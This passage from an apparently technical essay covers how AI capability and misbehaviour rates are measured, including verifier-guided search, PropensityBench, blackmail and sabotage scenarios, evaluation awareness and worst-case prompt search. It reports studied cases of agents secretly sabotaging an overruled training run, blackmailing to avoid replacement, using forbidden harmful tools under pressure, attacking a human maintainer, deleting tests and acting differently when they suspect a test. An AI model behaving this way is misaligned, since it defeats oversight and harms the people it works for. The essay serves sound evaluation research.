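The cause was early pruning. Between 77% and 89% of the failed searches contained a partial solution that could have led to the right answer, but the verifier ranked it too low and the search dropped it. Plain sampling never discards anything, so it keeps finding unusual solutions. The gap grew with difficulty. At 32 solutions, search with the second verifier was 3 points behind plain sampling on the easiest MATH problems and 24 points behind on the hardest. When the models had trained only on easier levels, it was 33 points behind on the hardest problems.

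An evaluator who uses a verifier to guide the search may therefore underestimate pass@k itself. Yu and colleagues found that choosing partial solutions partly at random, while favoring those with higher scores, kept a workable one more often. The models they used are small and old, and they didn't test whether larger verifiers would avoid the problem.

### Better verifiers narrow the gap

Zhao and colleagues got much better results by spending more computation on checking. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and then checked each one up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the solution as a formal-looking proof and searched for errors. If the top solutions had similar scores but different answers, the model compared them directly.

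| Problems | One response | Vote among 200 | Self-verification of 200 | Oracle choice from 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |

On the AIME problem where only one of 200 solutions was correct, self-verification identified that solution, giving it an average score of 0.98. The highest-scoring wrong answer got 0.76.

Zhao and colleagues found that, on problems where at least one solution was correct, checking became more accurate as the number of solutions grew. They had expected extra solutions to make the choice harder, since there would be more wrong ones to reject. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clearly written, and clear solutions are easier to check.

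This doesn't contradict the false-positive ceiling, which assumes fixed values of t and f. A verifier that gives its highest scores to clear, correct solutions has an ROC curve that is steep at those scores, so its ceiling can be near 100%. But the evidence is thin, because each score comes from a single run and AIME had only 15 problems. The method also did slightly worse than voting on one set of olympiad questions, and checking everything would have cost about $650 per AIME problem at the prices of the time.

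Careful prompting mattered too. When Zhao and colleagues collected difficult cases and simply asked other models of the period whether a solution was right, GPT-4o identified only 31% of the wrong ones. o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, identified 69%.

Another approach is to combine several weak verifiers, as the 2025 system Weaver does. Iyengar tested Weaver's scores on responses from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Picking the response with the highest combined score gave the right answer on 86% to 93% of 500 MATH problems, compared with about 81% when model judges picked. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Weaver's scores picked the right answer only about 43% of the time, while a single verdict from one judge did so 46% to 49% of the time.

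Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On the MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Going from one verdict to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and of correct ones from 93% to 96%, which left final accuracy almost unchanged. On GPQA, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones, and final accuracy rose by 4.8 points with 64 responses. For agents that carry out long tasks, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scoring scales, repeated evaluation and separate criteria all improve the verifier, and that best-of-n improves with it.

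### Tasks that check themselves

Whether pass@k is a fair estimate of capability therefore depends on how the user will recognize success. A proof checker comes close to an oracle. If it accepts a formal proof, the proof is valid, and the user can discard thousands of failures without reading them. She still has to check that the formal statement matches the question she meant to ask. An attacker trying to break into a computer also learns quickly whether an attempt has worked, although failed attempts may alert the defender. For tasks like these, pass@k is the right figure as long as the user can realistically make k attempts.

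Tests for ordinary software are less reliable, as the HumanEval results show, and evaluators can easily miss the problem. If an agent resamples until it passes a benchmark's tests, and the evaluator grades it with the same tests, every false positive counts as a success and the measured verifier gap is always zero. Stroebl and colleagues could detect the gap only because they graded with a second, larger set of tests.

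For other tasks, feedback is slow or expensive. Suppose a model proposes recipes for a new material, 1% of them work, and a laboratory needs a week to test each one. With 500 recipes, pass@k is over 99%, but if the laboratory tests them in random order, it will need about 100 weeks on average to find one that works. Reporting that the model "can" solve the problem would be misleading unless the budget included those weeks.

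A quick, imperfect verifier could still save most of the testing time. If it accepts every working recipe and 5% of the others, the laboratory needs to test only about six accepted recipes on average to find one that works. The verifier's own pick would be right only 17% of the time, so neither that figure nor pass@k measures what the model, verifier and laboratory can achieve together.

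## How propensity rates are measured, and how far they move

To measure a propensity, an evaluator defines the behavior, writes or generates situations in which it could occur, samples the model's responses, grades them and reports the share that show the behavior. The evaluator has to make choices at every step, and different reasonable choices can give very different rates for the same model.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for several kinds of misconduct by AI agents. In one scenario, a model works as the research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. It learns from old messages that it objected to a planned training run, that the project lead overruled it, and that the run starts that night. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and GPT-5.5 sorted the transcripts into categories.

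Measuring a propensity rate first requires deciding which behavior to count. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered with the training run without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but it told the team every time. Its sabotage rate is 65% if open interference counts and 0% if sabotage has to be secret. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11, so its rate is 95% under the first definition and 55% under the second.

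The second choice is which situations to test. Lynch and colleagues developed this one by testing and revising ideas, mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They were looking for failures, much as capability evaluators look for successes. They warn that another model's rate may be low only because nobody found the version of the scenario that would trigger the failure.

The evaluator decides how many runs to sample and how long each one lasts, and a longer run gives an agent more chances to misbehave. The judge that grades the responses also affects the measured rate. If it wrongly flags 2% of innocent responses, a behavior that never occurs will appear to have a rate of about 2%. Repeated ratings from the same judge help less than independent ones, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025),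 ten ratings of the same item by one model carried as much information as one or two independent ratings.

A propensity rate also depends on whether it is calculated per prompt or per response. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which gave a harmful result for 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The per-response rate would be more relevant because users receive individual responses.

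### PropensityBench

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) varied the situation step by step and measured how the rate changed. Their benchmark, built by the data company Scale AI and collaborators including several universities, has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources). Language models generated the scenarios from hand-written outlines, and 54 human reviewers checked them.

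In each scenario, an agent has a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault is in the software behind the tool, which it can't fix. It can only keep trying, give up or use the harmful tool.

The agent first gets 12 turns with no pressure. Then up to 12 increasingly urgent messages arrive, each followed by up to 12 more turns. The messages in a run share one of six themes, such as a deadline, a financial loss or a threat to replace the agent, and the senders range from automated systems to top executives. If the agent gives up, it gets the next message. A run counts as harmful if the agent calls the harmful tool at any point.

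The researchers also changed the harmful tool's name. In an example from Sehwag and Siegel's *Crumbling Under Pressure* (2025), "use_fake_data" becomes "use_synthetic_data". The tool does the same thing under either name, and the warning about its consequences stays in the instructions. The table gives the results for seven of the twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
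|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| **Average of all 12** | **18.6%** | **46.9%** | **64.2%** |

The rate for o3 is 18 times as high in the last column as in the first. Pressure also changes how the models rank. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe without pressure, but under pressure one uses the harmful tool in 12% of runs and the other in 78%. GPT-4o does better than o4-mini without pressure but much worse with it.

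When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, their answer was "no" over 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain these results.

Some of the increase under pressure may come from the extra turns, since an agent has 12 turns without pressure and up to 156 (13 rounds of 12) with it. If o3 had an independent 2.2% chance of using the harmful tool in each round, it would do so in about 25% of runs, more than the 10.5% observed. The rounds aren't independent, but extra chances could in principle account for o3's whole increase. They can't account for all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, because a 3.7% chance in each of 13 rounds gives a total chance of at most 48%, well short of the 78% observed. Running the same number of rounds with neutral reminders would separate the effect of pressure from that of repetition.

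The overall score also gives the four domains equal weight. With the alarming tool name, o4-mini used the harmful tool in 4.3% of biosecurity runs and 31.3% of cybersecurity runs, so weighting the domains differently would change its overall score of 15.8%.

On average, models chose the harmful option in 46.9% of the tested scenarios, in which the safe tool never works and somebody keeps pressing the agent to finish. Sehwag and Siegel overstate this result when they describe it as nearly half of all high-stakes scenarios.

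### Blackmail and evaluation awareness

The best-known propensity result comes from Anthropic's 2025 agentic misalignment study. In its blackmail scenario, a model working for a fictional company learns that it is about to be replaced and that the person responsible is having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Fortune also reported that the setup left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail.

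These figures measure something different from the PropensityBench averages. A 96% rate from repeated runs of one scenario estimates p(x), the elicitation probability, for a single situation. The rate is unweighted and doesn't measure how often such a situation comes up.

In another experiment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi's commentary on the study, reports that the model blackmailed 55% of the time when it said the scenario was real and 6.5% of the time when it said it was a test. The overall rate must have been between those two figures, far below the headline rate of 96%, so the two results can't come from splitting the headline runs into two groups. Asking the model to think about testing may itself have changed its behavior.

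Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues (2025), who showed that leading models can tell test transcripts from ones resembling real use. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Awareness is a bigger problem for propensity than for capability. A post from the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter suggests asking whether it would help a model's score to know about the test. Knowing that a physics problem is a test doesn't help anyone solve it, but knowing that somebody is checking for honesty may well make a model more honest. (A model could also fail a capability test on purpose, so the distinction isn't perfect.)

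The gap between 55% and 6.5% doesn't prove that awareness reduced the blackmail. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote rather than assigning its belief at random, so something else in its reasoning could have affected both its stated belief and its decision.

Later results differ on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning mentioned a test and 39% of those where it didn't. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs where it suspected a test and 4 of the 8 where it didn't. Lynch and colleagues rightly call this weak evidence either way.

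The effect may depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) separates reasoning such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from reasoning about a test of the model's boundaries. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought it was showing its ability. When the researchers inserted such thoughts at the start of the model's reasoning, 10 of 11 insertions moved compliance in the expected direction. Inserting thoughts gives better evidence of a causal effect than sorting runs afterward. One *SayDo* episode fits the same pattern: the model suspected a test, considered refusing a hazardous pouring task, decided that the test probably called for pouring, and poured.

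Researchers also try to suppress evaluation awareness by altering the model's internal activity, a technique called steering. If misbehavior then rises, they may conclude that awareness had been limiting it. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the alteration may also directly weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Misbehavior would then rise even if the model's beliefs about being tested had no effect on it.

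The 2026 follow-up study by Lynch and colleagues uses new scenarios, so it doesn't replicate the blackmail rates. They say Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. That progress is hard to judge from the blackmail rate alone, because newer models may have learned to recognize such a widely discussed scenario.

### Why a thousand responses can be worth thirty-nine

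Suppose an evaluator writes 20 situations, samples 50 responses to each, and finds the behavior in 300 of the 1,000 responses. The rate is 30%, and the usual formula for independent samples gives a margin of error of plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. That margin is far too narrow for estimating the rate across similar situations in general.

Responses to the same situation aren't independent evidence about other situations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that they share the prompt's difficulty, its topic and whatever influence it has on the model. If one situation nearly always produces the behavior, the fiftieth response to it adds almost no information beyond the first few.

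Let k be the number of situations and m the number of responses to each. Let B be the variance of p(x) between situations, and W the average variance of the responses within a situation. The variance of the measured rate is then

(B + W/m) / k.

More responses per situation shrink the W part but leave B alone. Only more situations reduce the uncertainty that comes from B. The share of the total variance that lies between situations is called the intraclass correlation:

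ρ = B / (B + W).

It is 0 if every situation has the same elicitation probability and 1 if each situation either always or never produces the behavior. Dividing the true variance by the variance we would get from km independent responses gives the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

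design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 50 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 responses carry as much information as about 39 independent ones (1,000/25.5). The table shows what other ways of allocating the budget would give, assuming the same correlation and a measured rate of 30%.

| Situations | Responses to each | Total responses | Worth in independent responses | 95% margin |
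|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | ±20 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 33 | ±16 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 | ±14 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 40 | ±14 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±3 points |

With 20 situations, sampling more responses can never provide more information than 20/0.5, or 40, independent responses would. The first 100 responses already provide most of that information. Writing 180 more situations would help far more than resampling the old ones, though writing a good situation takes much longer than generating a response.

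The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and evaluators should estimate the real value from their data. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, the correlation was 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.9, so 2,400 answers gave only as much precision as 407 independent ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that corrects for this by adding a term for how scores within each group vary together. Paraphrases of one question belong in the same group because they aren't meaningfully separate situations. With few groups, even the corrected standard error tends to be too small. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum, so ±14 points is probably too narrow for the evaluator with 20 situations.

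The narrow margin is about right if she only wants the average over those 20 situations. When every model gets the same situations, comparisons between models are also more precise than they look in the table, because a situation that raises every model's rate doesn't affect the difference between the rates.

PropensityBench has enough scenarios that sampling error is small compared with the 30-point change in score from renaming the tool. The ±0.6-point margin on o3's score of 10.5% covers only the spread over three runs of the same scenarios, but even if 979 independent scenarios each gave one result, the standard error would be only about one point.

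The sabotage scenario is at the other extreme. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly intervened in 11 of 20 runs, which gives a standard 95% interval of 34% to 74%, but that interval covers only further runs of the same scenario. B can't be estimated from a single situation, so there is no way to calculate how far the rate would move in another one.

### Do contrived situations matter?

Critics say that rates from invented scenarios are weak evidence of how models ordinarily behave. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter cites a benchmark question in which a traveler to Thailand asks whether to choose an elephant trek or an elephant sanctuary. The question never mentions animal welfare, but people who compare the two are usually making an ethical point. DeepSeek's reasoning began by noting that the user was probably looking for an ethical choice. A good answer may show only that the model recognized the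 kind of question, and the same model might ignore animal welfare when booking a whole trip on its own.

Contrived scenarios can also exaggerate bad behavior. In a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the blackmail researchers acknowledged that their prompts put a lot of important information close together. They compared this to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun shown on stage must later go off. A model that reads about an affair and its own replacement may produce blackmail because that seems like the natural next step in the story. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives this explanation some support. In its experiments, models trained to be more sycophantic were better at spotting signs of a test, which would help them do what researchers seem to expect.

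Kaur compared two popular benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By one measure of word overlap, prompts within the benchmarks had a similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. Kaur also points out that a perfect score on one set of prompts puts no upper limit on the harm rate over another, unless we assume something that links the two. Without such an assumption, a 96% blackmail rate in one scenario also puts no lower limit on the rate in ordinary use.

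Defenders of such tests reply that evaluators shouldn't rely on ordinary use to find rare failures. Sehwag and colleagues added pressure because models with safety training seldom choose a harmful option in a neutral setting. In the earlier example of the coding assistant, tasks with no valid fix made up 9 in every 10,000 but caused almost half of the deleted tests. An evaluator would need to sample about 55,000 everyday tasks at random to see 50 of that kind, and writing 50 is much less work. Kaur similarly argues that attack prompts unlike ordinary traffic may still resemble what attackers send. Nobody can check this properly without a large public collection of real attacks, which Kaur says doesn't seem to exist.

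This reply justifies testing rare situations, but forecasting real behavior from the measured rates also requires knowing how often each situation occurs in real use. The reply is also strongest for situations that could plausibly arise. Software tools often fail and managers press for results, so the basic setup of PropensityBench is easy to imagine in practice, even if twelve escalating messages are not. The blackmail scenario requires a less likely combination of events.

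Still, something similar has happened. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. After a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. This incident shows that agents can behave this way outside a test, but we can't calculate a rate from it without knowing how many agents have had their work rejected.

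## Why reweighting situations moves a rate and not a maximum

The coding assistant's deletion rate was 0.07% under one set of weights and 34% under another, while its maximum stayed at 0.95. The same thing can happen with any set of situations, because the two formulas use the weights differently.

### What the weights do in each formula

The support of a distribution is the set of situations to which it gives any weight above zero. With the weights written in, the maximum is

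M = max p(x), over all x with w(x) > 0.

The weights affect the maximum M only by determining which situations are included. A situation that becomes a million times rarer is still in the support, so its p(x) still counts in full. Two evaluators who disagree about how common each situation is will get the same M if they agree on which ones can occur.

Adding situations can raise M but can't lower it, because the situation that produced the old maximum is still included. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports that the riskiest queries in a set get riskier according to a power law as the set gets larger, so the measured maximum tends to keep rising as a search grows. Adding situations can also lower a rate. If ten equally weighted situations give a rate of 20%, adding 990 more in which the behavior never occurs lowers it to 0.2%.

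The rate is also linear in the weights. If a fraction a of the tasks is replaced by new ones with a rate of N, the overall rate becomes

(1 − a)·R + a·N.

Suppose a product misbehaves in 0.01% of its tasks. Then a new group of customers begins to supply 1% of the tasks, and the product misbehaves in 20% of theirs. The overall rate rises to 0.21%, about 21 times what it was, although the other 99% of tasks are the same as before.

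There is a limit to how far a rate can move. Let w and v be two sets of weights over the same situations. Their total variation distance is

TV = ½ · Σ |v(x) − w(x)|,

which is the amount of weight we have to move to turn one set into the other. When we move a little weight from one situation to another, the rate changes by that weight times the difference between their elicitation probabilities. This difference is at most 1, so the rate can't shift by more than TV. It shifts by exactly TV if all the weight moves from situations where the behavior never occurs to situations where it always does. Going from everyday to equal weights in the coding example moves 0.74 of the weight and raises the rate by 0.34.

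This limit is useful for common behaviors but much less useful for rare ones. If two distributions are 0.01 apart, a rate of 30% under the first must be between 29% and 31% under the second. But a rate of 0.01% could become 1.01%, which is 101 times as high. An evaluator who samples a hundred tasks from each distribution might not notice that they differ.

### What reweighting does to the cost of a search

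M doesn't depend on the weights, but they can affect how much work it takes to find a situation that shows the behavior. Suppose an evaluator draws situations at random from the reference distribution and samples one response to each. Her chance of seeing the behavior on each draw equals the rate. The table shows her chance of seeing it at least once, before and after a reweighting that cuts the rate to a tenth.

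| Chance of a hit per draw | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 63% | 99.995% |

The reweighting cuts the rate by a factor of ten, and ten times as many draws make up for it. Someone looking for a single success pays more and gets the same answer. For an operator with a million tasks, the same change means 1,000 incidents instead of 10,000. (If hits became a billion times rarer, random search would fail in practice, even though M would be the same.)

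Capability evaluators can avoid even this extra work, since they don't have to draw situations at random. They write the instructions they expect to work best, regardless of how often real users write anything similar.

Someone estimating a rate can't ignore how situations are weighted. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, formally defines the task as estimating the chance that a model's output has some property when the input is drawn from a given distribution. In *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, Wu and Hilton (2025) contrast this with adversarial training, where developers look for an input on which the model does badly and train on it. Their alternative is to estimate how much of the distribution's weight such inputs hold.

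Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, lets an evaluator oversample the requests where a behavior is common and correct for it afterward. Suppose one kind of request makes up 1 in 10,000 real requests, and she makes it half of her test. These requests are then 5,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so she counts each occurrence of the behavior on them as 1/5,000 of an occurrence. If the behavior appears in 30% of these requests, they contribute 0.003 percentage points to its rate in real use. She can measure the 30% with relatively few test requests, but she has to get the 1 in 10,000 from another source. If the true share is 1 in 1,000, the contribution is ten times as large.

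### A family of summaries between the average and the maximum

An evaluator may have a rough idea of the weights without trusting them exactly. She can then ask how high the rate could go if no situation were more than c times as common as she thinks. In symbols, she looks for the highest rate over all weights v with

v(x) ≤ c · w(x), for every x.

The highest rate comes from giving the situation with the highest p(x) as much weight as the cap allows, then doing the same for the next highest, until the weights add up to 1. Each situation used gets c times its original weight, so the total reaches 1 once these situations account for 1/c of the original weight. The highest rate is therefore the average of p(x) over the 1/c of the original distribution with the highest p(x). Financial analysts use the same quantity for losses and call it conditional value at risk.

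The table applies this to three invented models, each tested in 1,000 equally weighted situations. The first has an elicitation probability of 0.5 in ten situations and zero in the rest. The second always shows the behavior in one situation and never in the others. The third has a probability of 0.005 in every situation.

| Cap c | Situations averaged | Ten at 0.5 | One at 1 | All at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
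| 1 | all 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | worst 100 | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | worst 10 | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | worst 1 | 50% | 100% | 0.5% |

With a cap of 1, the evaluator can't change the weights, so she gets the ordinary rate. With a large enough cap, she can put all the weight on the worst situation and get the maximum. The first and third models have the same rate, but the first is ten times worse if the weights could be off by a factor of ten. The second model looks safer than the first until the cap is high enough for its one bad situation to dominate.

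Reporting the whole column gives readers more information than reporting only the first or last row. An operator whose customers resemble the test population can use the first row, and one whose customers differ from it can use a row further down. Choosing c still requires judgment, but one number is easier to argue about than a thousand separate weights.

The method gives no protection against situations that the evaluator never thought of, because a situation with zero weight keeps zero weight however large c is. It is also sensitive to sampling noise, because it selects the situations with the worst measured results. Suppose she samples ten responses per situation from the third model. She can expect about 50 hits among the 10,000 responses, in roughly 49 situations. The worst 100 situations by measured rate would contain all 50 hits in their 1,000 responses. Their measured rate would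 be 5%, the same as the first model's, although the true value is 0.5%. To tell the two models apart, she has to draw new responses to the 100 situations she selected. The first model's rate will stay near 5%, while the third model's will fall to about 0.5%.

### Why not take the maximum for propensities too?

If the maximum is much steadier than the average, evaluators could report it for propensities too. One advantage is that no weighting of a set of situations can produce a rate above the set's maximum, M. An operator who knew that M was 0.001 could expect at most one incident per thousand tasks, on average, without knowing anything about her customers.

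But M is rarely that low. A user can ask a model to repeat a false sentence word for word or to write the lines of a character who lies, and any model that follows instructions well will usually do it. So if the behavior is "states something false", M is close to 1 for nearly every useful model, and an honest model gets the same score as a dishonest one. Developers can train a model to refuse more serious requests, but then M mostly measures whether someone can get around that training. In both cases, M describes what people can make the model do, which is closer to a capability than a propensity.

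A search also can't establish the upper limit that the operator wants, just as a failed search can't rule out a capability.

Excluding prompts that directly ask for the behavior helps only partly. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer, and includes 117 reworded instructions that lead to unsafe actions. The researchers found 50 by searching against Claude 4.5 Haiku and 67 by searching against Claude 4.5 Opus, and human annotators checked the results. The original instructions caused no harm in baseline tests, but each rewording consistently produced unsafe behavior in the agent it was found on. The maximum over rewordings of these tasks would therefore be close to 1, compared with a measured rate of zero for the original wording. But the researchers kept only rewordings that worked, so the 117 successes can't be used to estimate how often an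 ordinary rewording would cause harm.

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) object to using worst-case results to measure propensity. They argue that such tests sample a tiny region of possible situations, chosen to provoke the model, so the results can't distinguish behavior that appears only under contrived provocation from behavior that the model would show reliably across the situations that matter.

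Some tests combine a maximum with an average, which makes their results easy to misread. BLOOM is an automated auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios for a named behavior, plays the user and scores the conversations. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) used it to test whether Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, would encourage self-harm in 100 scenarios. With one conversation per scenario, the average severity score, converted from a 0-to-10 scale to a percentage, was 23.5%. When the researchers ran several conversations per scenario and kept the highest-scoring one, the average was 51.0%. The second figure is thus an average across scenarios of the maximum within each. Neither figure is the share of conversations in which the model encouraged self-harm.

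Worst-case searches are still useful for fixing a model. Skapars and Manino argue that a specific example of misbehavior is more useful to developers than an estimated probability, because they can study the example to find the cause, use it as training data, or improve a monitor meant to catch the behavior. But the highest score found in such a search doesn't measure how the model usually behaves.

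### Searching only realistic prompts

A compromise is to search hard for misbehavior, but only among prompts a real user might write. BLOOM does some of this through its grading, since it tells the judge to give a lower score if the simulated user directly instructed the model to show the behavior.

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes models trained to write prompts that bring out a specified behavior, and treats the search as a problem of posterior inference. In general, this means asking which prompt is likely to have come before the behavior, given that the behavior occurred. By Bayes' rule, that probability is

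w(x) · p(x) / R.

A prompt therefore scores well if it is reasonably common and likely to work. In the coding example, this search would return situation C about half the time and D only 13% of the time, although D has the highest p(x). The result depends on what w(x) represents. If it measures how natural a prompt sounds, the search may favor natural-sounding prompts that hardly anyone sends.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, took this work further in June 2025 with its propensity bound, or PRBO. Its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes the PRBO as a lower limit on how often and how much a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents to write realistic prompts. The target model responds to each prompt, a judge model grades the response, and training makes the agent more likely to write prompts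 that earn high grades. According to *oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, a post by a Transluce co-founder, the judge looked for harmful advice that was "realistic, authentic, and unexpected".

Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2025) that rare behaviors almost never get a reward. If p(x) is one in a hundred thousand, nearly every prompt gets a zero, so the rewards don't show whether the agent's latest change helped. Transluce addressed this by sampling from a separate proposal model, which gives a smoother reward.

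Chowdhury (2025), one of the developers, called the PRBO a variational lower bound. The standard bound of this type works as follows. Let π(y) be the probability that the target model writes response y to prompt x, and q(y) the probability that the proposal model writes it. Suppose that the proposal model writes only responses that show the behavior. Then

log p(x) ≥ the average of log π(y) − log q(y), over responses y drawn from q.

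The average of π(y)/q(y) over the proposal model's responses equals the total probability that the target gives to those responses. This total can't exceed p(x), because all of those responses show the behavior. The average of the logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the average of log(π(y)/q(y)) is at most log p(x).

Suppose only three responses show the behavior, and the target produces them with probabilities 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001, so p(x) is 0.001. A proposal model that always produces the first response gives a lower bound of 0.0006. If it divides its responses evenly between the first two, the bound rises to about 0.00085. If it produces all three in the same proportions as the target, the bound is exactly 0.001.

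The agent can learn from this because a new prompt that raises the probability of a harmful response from one in a billion to one in ten million also raises the bound, even though neither prompt would produce the behavior in a few thousand samples. Calculating the bound requires the target's probability for each response, which anyone can compute for a model with public weights. Transluce tested Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which all have public weights.

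The agents found previously unknown behaviors, including models that encouraged self-harm in response to prompts that seemed ordinary. According to the co-founder's post, the PRBO work and the earlier investigator agents together searched more than 40 million tokens of input and also found hallucinations, anger at the user and responses that reinforced delusions. These behaviors can therefore occur without an obvious attack. A search that finds nothing doesn't show that a model is safe, because a low bound may only mean that the proposal model was poor.

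Transluce's follow-up, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), collected over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior from six newer open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. Each pattern appears in response to a single user prompt. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when a user asked in English about the ethics of throwing someone off an overcrowded lifeboat.

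Chowdhury and colleagues searched for prompts that bring out a behavior, both by gradually changing prompts and by generating and testing large numbers of them. They found that automated searches often exploit gaps in the judge's rubric. Their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, so people reviewed the flagged conversations and the researchers revised the rubrics until the judge agreed with the reviewers. After the search, the researchers grouped similar prompts and sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behavior occurred. Some behaviors appeared in 1% of responses, while others appeared consistently.

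A model's misbehavior rate on one prompt, even if measured accurately, contributes to the overall rate only in proportion to the prompt's weight. If a model misbehaves in 20% of its responses to a prompt that makes up one in a million requests, this proves only that the overall rate is at least 0.00002%. A prompt with one exact wording is usually much rarer than one in a million, because few users choose the same words.

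Researchers at Anthropic try to avoid this problem with abstractive red-teaming, a 2026 method that searches for categories of queries, rather than single prompts, that often lead the model to violate a principle it is supposed to follow. Each category is a plain-language description that covers many possible queries. The researchers argue that fixed test sets contain too few queries to catch rare failures, while prompt optimization finds specific queries that are unlikely to appear in that form in real use.

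A category of queries can be common enough for its share of traffic to be measured. If it makes up 0.1% of traffic and the model fails on 30% of its queries, it adds 0.03 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The search supplies at most the 30%, not the category's share of traffic, and Schwettmann acknowledges the same limitation in Transluce's methods.

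## What a maximum still depends on

A capability estimate still depends on how many attempts the evaluator gives the system, what the prompt may contain, which scaffold is used and what counts as a success. Any of these decisions can change the result a great deal, even though changing how common each situation is doesn't change the maximum.

### Limits on attempts and input

Suppose a program types letters at random from the 26-letter alphabet. Its chance of producing a particular 20-letter string is 1/26²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁹, per try. Because this is above zero, the program will almost certainly type the string given enough tries. But at a billion tries per second, it would need over 400 billion years for a 50% chance. With no limit on the number of tries, the program can type every 20-letter string, so we learn nothing about it from the claim that it can type this one.

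In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that even picking tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of samples. A claim about what a language model can do therefore needs to specify a feasible number of attempts.

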